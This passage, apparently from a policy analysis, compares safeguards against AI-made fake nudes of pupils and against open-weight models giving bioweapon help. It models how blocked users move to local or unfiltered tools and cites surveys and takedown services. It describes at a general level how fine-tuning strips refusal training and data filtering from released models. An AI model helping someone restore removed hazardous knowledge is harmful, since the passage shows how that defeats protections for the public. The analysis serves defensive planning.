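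Britain's Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the helpline Childline, instead asks the child to send in the picture or a link to it. Analysts look at the picture, and if it is illegal they add its hash to the list they share with companies and try to get any public copies removed. The child has to let a stranger see the picture, but companies can be more confident in the hash because a trained person has checked the picture. According to the UK government, reports to the service that involved sextortion rose from 19 in 2022 to 394 in 2025, though some of the rise may be because more people know about the service.

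The law increasingly requires removal. Since May 2026, the American TAKE IT DOWN Act (separate from NCMEC's service of the same name) has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. It covers AI-made fakes of real people as well as photographs. People can misuse a fast removal rule to suppress lawful content, so platforms should let the poster appeal.

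These services can't always help victims of fakes, because a victim needs a copy of the file to hash it. A girl may know about a fake nude only because a friend saw it on Snapchat before it vanished. Her friends may also be afraid to save it as evidence, because possessing it can be a crime. Schools should therefore tell pupils in advance to report such a picture to an adult at once and let the police or a hotline deal with the file.

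A takedown request also can't reach copies inside encrypted chats. WhatsApp can't compare a victim's hash with messages it can't read, and having every phone make the comparison would be client-side scanning. A recipient can still report the picture, and a WhatsApp group's administrator can delete it for all members, though not from the phones of those who have saved it. The victim depends on a school, a parent or the police to get those people to delete their saved copies. Submitting the hash is still worthwhile when a picture has appeared only in a private group, because participating companies may then catch it when someone first tries to post it in public.

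## Choosing a combination in two worked cases

A school, an app company or a regulator cannot adopt every safeguard, and one that works well alone may add little to the others. Six steps help in choosing between them:

1. Name the harm and decide when it is complete.
2. List the routes to the harm, such as a hosted app or a local model, and estimate what share of attempts takes each route.
3. For each measure and route, estimate the coverage (the share of attempts the measure reaches) and the effect (the share of those it stops). A filter that refuses 90% of abusive requests but runs on only half of the apps stops 45% of attempts.
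4. Estimate displacement as the share of blocked users who will succeed by another route.
5. Write down who loses privacy, including people who have done nothing wrong. Reject a measure if this cost is out of proportion to the harm it would prevent.
6. Before starting, choose signs that would show that the plan is failing, and decide what to change if they appear.

### Fake nudes of classmates

Suppose, using invented numbers, that pupils in one region make 1,000 attempts in a year to create a fake nude of a classmate and show it to others. They use hosted apps for 700 and local models for 300. Interface checks stop 90% of the hosted attempts, or 630, which leaves 370 of the 1,000.

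If half of the 630 blocked pupils then succeed with a local model, 685 attempts get through, so checks that stopped 90% of hosted attempts have reduced the total by less than a third. If a recipient measure, such as blocking nude pictures on pupils' phones, also stops 40% of attempts on every route, 411 get through.

In general, let *H* be the number of hosted attempts and *L* the number of local ones. Interface checks block a share *b* of the hosted attempts, a share *d* of the blocked users succeed elsewhere, and the recipient measure stops a share *r* of whatever remains. The number of successful attempts is

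(*L* + *H*(1 − *b*) + *Hbd*) × (1 − *r*).

| Blocked users who succeed elsewhere | Interface checks alone | Recipient measure alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 370 | 600 | 222 |
| 25% | 528 | 600 | 317 |
| 50% | 685 | 600 | 411 |
| 75% | 843 | 600 | 506 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |

Interface checks work better than the recipient measure when *d* is below 1 − *r*(*H* + *L*)/(*Hb*), which is about 37% here. If the recipient measure stops only 20% of attempts, the break-even point rises to 68%.

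Removing tools from hosting sites and app stores does little alone but can add a lot to interface checks. If it stops 60 of the 300 local attempts and none of those pupils switch to a hosted app, 940 attempts still succeed, so someone who ranked the three measures separately would drop it. But if removal also makes replacements harder to find, so that only 25% of blocked users succeed elsewhere instead of 50%, adding it to the interface checks cuts successes from 685 to about 468.

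The ranking also depends on the first step, deciding when the harm is complete. These figures are based on the harm being complete when other people see the picture, but a sexual picture of a pupil under 18 is CSAM as soon as somebody makes it. Blocking the picture on classmates' phones does not prevent its creation. If that is the aim, interface checks are better at any level of displacement below 100%.

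The 90% is also optimistic, because many undressing apps exist to do what the filter would refuse, and their owners won't install one voluntarily. If only half of the hosted attempts go through services that run the checks, 685 attempts succeed even if no blocked pupil switches tools. Blocked pupils could also switch to a hosted app without the checks, which is easier than installing a local model.

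### Replacing the invented numbers

Surveys give some idea of how many young people become victims. UNICEF's estimate covers 11 countries, while Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) and Steel's *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (2026) surveyed young Americans.

| Survey | People asked | Result | Main reason for caution |
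|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, autumn 2024 | 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them | Asks about a whole lifetime, not one year |
| UNICEF | About 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country | Up to 1 in 25 in some countries within a year | Rates differ between countries |
| Common Sense Media | 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17, autumn 2025 | About 5% had seen AI-made sexual content of themselves | May include pictures they made themselves |
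| Steel | 557 Americans aged 13 to 17, January 2025 | 36% said someone had made such an image of them without consent | Only 967 of 9,098 parents agreed to take part |

The 36% figure is far above the others. Parents could read the questions before deciding, so the families who agreed may have been unusual. Steel calls the victimisation figures a lower bound because the survey left out abuse by adults, but that doesn't correct for who took part. A planner should start from about 5% and treat even that as rough.

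Much less is known about routes. Only 24 people in Thorn's survey admitted making a deepfake nude of someone else. Of these, 70% had downloaded the tool from an app store, and 30% said they hadn't needed to download anything. These figures resemble the example's 700/300 split but measure something different, since an app from a store may send the photograph to a server, and a website almost certainly does. Local models may therefore be rarer among schoolchildren than the example assumes. If 950 of the 1,000 attempts used hosted apps, interface checks would outperform the recipient measure until displacement reached 53%.

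Of the same 24 people, 27% said they had never shown the picture to anyone. A measure on classmates' phones can't affect those cases, and the victims may never learn of them. When pictures do spread, they often spread where outsiders can't see them. Common Sense Media found that among teenagers who had shared AI-made sexual content or knew someone who had, 48% mentioned private group chats and 55% mentioned disappearing stories.

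None of these surveys asked blocked users what they did next, so displacement is the hardest number to replace. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied three other websites after Mr. Deepfakes closed in May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. They used activity in other kinds of pornography on each site to estimate what its deepfake activity would have been without these events. Actual deepfake activity was higher than estimated on all three sites, and the increases lasted.

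One of the sites that displaced users could move to already had 12,151 people posting in its deepfake section, compared with 1,880 on Mr. Deepfakes. But the rise in posting on the larger site began before the closure, which suggests that deepfakes were becoming more popular anyway. It's also impossible to tell from the number of extra posts what share of Mr. Deepfakes' users moved.

Research on other crimes is more encouraging. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed more than 100 evaluations of measures that make offences harder to commit in particular situations. They found displacement in 26% of the instances where researchers had looked for it, and benefits that spread beyond the measure's target in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that when displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than the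 gain.

Displacement is probably higher for AI tools than for burglary, because a burglar who moves to another district has to learn new streets, while someone looking for another image tool may need only a link. This is especially likely among people who already belong to forums that share such tools, whereas a schoolboy who followed an advertisement to an app may give up. Until someone measures displacement, a planner should repeat the calculation with rates of 25%, 50% and 75% and prefer a combination that does well at all three.

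### When the same people get past every measure

Multiplying the success rates gave 411, but this assumes that the recipient measure stops 40% of the pupils who are left. These pupils include everyone who was willing to look for another tool, and they may also be better at getting round a block on a phone.

Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 attempts come from casual users and 400 from determined ones. The recipient measure stops 60% of the casual attempts and 10% of the determined ones, or 40% overall. If the 315 blocked pupils who gave up were all casual, the remaining 685 attempts are 285 casual and 400 determined. The recipient measure now stops 171 casual attempts and 40 determined ones, or 31% overall. That leaves 474 successes, compared with 411 if it still stopped 40%.

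The chance of getting past two measures is the chance of getting past the first multiplied by the chance that someone who got past the first also gets past the second. Assuming that measures fail independently when they don't creates an error that grows with each measure added. If three measures each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, but if the same 10% of users can defeat all three, 100 in 1,000 succeed.

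It therefore helps to choose measures that fail for different reasons. Skill with software helps a pupil get past an app's filter and install a local model, but it does not stop a classmate from telling a teacher. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may both miss the same unusual request, so a second one may add little.

For fake nudes, the best safeguards to start with are compulsory checks in image apps and the removal of tools that lack them. These prevent pictures from being made without requiring anyone to read a chat. Default warnings on children's phones and a quick way for classmates to report a picture can then limit the spread of any that are still made. A classifier that scans every encrypted chat and reports matches might catch some of the remaining pictures, but it fails the fifth step because of its false alarms.

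### Hazardous biological knowledge in an open-weight model

Suppose a developer has trained a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and must decide whether to publish the weights. The harm occurs when the weapon infects people. Before that, the attacker has to learn how to make it, obtain materials and do the laboratory work, so several parties have a chance to intervene.

The attacker could ask the model as released, fine-tune it to restore missing knowledge, download a copy that someone else has altered, or give it scientific papers to read. An older model or the papers alone might also be enough. None of these routes involves sending anything to a victim. Forwarding limits don't help if the attacker keeps the answer, and hash matching is designed to detect known images. A warning on the attacker's screen would tell them nothing new, because they asked for the answer.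 Message reporting could help if an accomplice changed their mind, but nobody can rely on that.

The release decision matters most because publishing the weights permanently gives up every interface check. The developer should keep them private if fine-tuning tests show that the model can give serious help that existing open models can't.

Displacement in this case depends on the alternatives. If an equally capable open model already has the knowledge, almost everyone the new model fails to help can use that model instead, and *d* is close to 100%. If no such model exists, *d* is much lower, though a capable attacker may still find what they need in the literature. Unlike a school, the developer can get some direct evidence by asking existing models the same questions.

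Data filtering, as in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, works best against people who can't restore the knowledge it removed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people want to misuse the model and five of them can restore it. Filtering stops the other 95 until one of the five publishes a copy of the model with the knowledge restored. After that, it stops only those who can't find the copy.

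Supplier checks still work after an altered copy appears, but their coverage matters more than their average success. If nine of ten DNA suppliers always catch a dangerous order and the tenth never checks, an attacker who picks one supplier at random fails 90% of the time, but one who can try all ten always succeeds. If the nine suppliers report every dangerous order and a report ends the attempt, the success rate falls back to 10%. Sharing reports could compromise an innocent laboratory's privacy, so suppliers should ask the customer for an explanation first.

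Filtering and supplier checks fail for partly different reasons, because someone skilled at training models won't necessarily have a laboratory address that convinces a supplier. But a well-funded group might have both, and in this case it could be unacceptable for even a small share of attackers to get past both safeguards. The developer should base the decision on what the most capable plausible attacker could do, and use the average only to compare measures that pass that test.

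### The measures compared

The ratings of evidence in this table refer to preventing harm, which is often less certain than whether the technology works.

| Measure | What someone must see | Works with encrypted messages? | Works with a local model? | Evidence | Privacy cost, and who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Training data | Yes | Yes, until fine-tuning restores the knowledge | Good for biology in tests; thin for images | None for users |
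| Refusal training and unlearning | Nothing after release | Yes | Only against users who don't alter the model | Strong evidence that fine-tuning defeats them | None |
| Staged release | Early use on the developer's servers | Yes | Only before the weights are public | Weak | Small; testers and early users |
| Identity and age checks at sign-up | A document, card or face | Yes | No | Weak | Medium; every customer |
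| Prompt and output classifiers | Requests and answers | Yes | No | Good for weapons; weak for scams | Medium; every customer |
| Account review and bans | Stored requests | Yes | No | Weak | High; every customer, above all those flagged by mistake |
| Signed records and watermarks | The file or text | Yes, if the mark survives | Rarely; users can leave it out | Mixed for beliefs; poor for sexual images | Low with a shared key; high for users if marks identify them |
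| Removing models, apps and advertisements | Public listings and test results | Yes | Partly; old copies remain | Moderate, with clear signs of displacement | Very low; uploaders and sellers |
| Contact and forwarding limits | Connections and forward counts | Yes | Yes | Moderate for slowing spread | Low; all users |
| User reports with franking | Messages a recipient reports | Yes | Yes | Good for harassment; poor in groups that want the content | Low; people in the reported chat |
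| Analysis of account behaviour | Who contacts whom, and when | Yes | Yes | Moderate for spam; error rates unknown | Medium; all users |
| Tracing the first sender | Records about every message | Conflicts with strict encryption | Yes, but doesn't find the maker | Weak | High; everyone who sends messages |
| Reporting scanner for known images | Every picture, on the phone | Conflicts with strict encryption | Misses new images | Good for finding old CSAM | High; all users |
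| Reporting scanner for new images | Every picture, on the phone | Conflicts with strict encryption | Yes | Weak; most flags would be wrong | Very high; all users, especially families |
| Nudity warnings or blocks without reports | Pictures, on the phone | Yes | Yes | Limited, mostly from companies | Low for warnings; adults bear the cost of age checks |
| Scam warnings without reports | Calls or texts, on the phone | Only where the phone's software can read or hear them | Yes | Limited, mostly from companies | Low; the phone's owner |
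| Lessons, fact-checks and tiplines | Nothing, or messages people forward | Yes | Yes | Moderate; small effects that often fade | Low; people who forward messages |
| Call-backs, payee checks and payment delays | The payment | Yes | Yes | Plausible but rarely tested | Very low; bank customers |
| DNA-order checks | Orders and customers | Yes | Yes | Good at suppliers that keep them current | Low; laboratories |
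| Takedown by hash | A file or hash from the victim | No, only on services that can read files | Yes | Counts of requests, not of results | Low; the victim |

A measure can work even when messages are encrypted and models run locally, yet still be useless against a particular harm. Payment delays work very well under both conditions, but they do nothing for a girl whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her.

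### Measuring results without seeing the channel

Whoever runs the plan can't count pictures in encrypted chats or prompts on home computers, so they have to judge results by other evidence. Victim surveys are the most direct method because they cover harm from every tool and channel. But they miss victims who don't know a picture of them exists, and some victims won't tell an interviewer what happened.

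A survey also has to be large enough to detect a change. Two surveys the size of Thorn's could just about detect a fall in victims from 6% to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 6% to 5%, each survey would need about 8,000 people. Asking people whether they have ever been abused hides progress, since past victims still answer yes after the abuse has stopped. UNICEF's question about the past year is more useful for tracking change.

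Hotline and police reports are quicker and cheaper, but they depend on people coming forward. In Thorn's survey, 53% of those who hadn't been victims said they would tell the police, yet only 21% of the 82 victims had done so. A fall in reports could also mean that victims have become less willing to seek help. Thorn (2026) found that preteens had become less likely to tell anyone or get help in person after an online sexual experience, often because they feared shame and judgement.

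A survey can correct for this if it asks victims whether they reported. If a hotline receives 210 reports and 21% of victims use it, there were about 1,000 cases. If the share who use it falls to 14%, 210 reports would correspond to about 1,500 cases.

Reports of fraud can fall while fraud itself is rising. According to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), a survey of households in England and Wales estimated 4.2 million incidents of fraud in the year to March 2025, up 31%. Over the same period, offences recorded by Action Fraud, the public reporting service, fell by 4% to 299,046.

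AI fraud is even harder to count, because the victim has to notice the AI. The City of London Police (2026) counted 956 reports in which victims identified AI as a factor in the year to March 2026, up from 193, and reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. AI fraud may have grown that quickly, but victims may also have become more suspicious of AI, and a new reporting system replaced Action Fraud partway through the year. General surveys don't separate AI fraud from other fraud. AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* (2026) found that about 38% of American adults say they have lost money to fraud of any kind. A bank testing a safeguard would do better to count money lost to impersonation scams, whether or not AI produced the voice.

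To audit tool supply, auditors regularly search app stores, hosting sites and advertisements for tools that can digitally undress people. They should weight each tool by its downloads or visits, since one popular app can do more damage than many rarely used ones. Audits find tools with recognisable names but miss those that people trade privately, so when a seller switches to coded language, it can look as if a safeguard has reduced supply. Updating the search terms and searching the sites where users are likely to go next reduces this bias.

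Test purchases show whether a safeguard works on the day of the test. A tester can ask an app to undress an AI-generated adult, try to sign up as a child, or, with official approval, send a DNA supplier a disguised order. The results show what is possible but not how often people do it. They also tend to make a company's safeguards look better than they are if the company recognises the testers or has learned their usual requests. Repeating some tests unchanged allows year-to-year comparison, while new tests from unfamiliar accounts show whether the company has fixed more than the problems covered by the old tests.

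Comparing these methods can reveal displacement. If apps refuse more requests and test purchases fail more often, but surveys find as many victims as before, blocked users are probably succeeding elsewhere. The next step is to ask recent victims, and the schools that handled their cases, which tool the culprit used, and then to try to learn where people found it.
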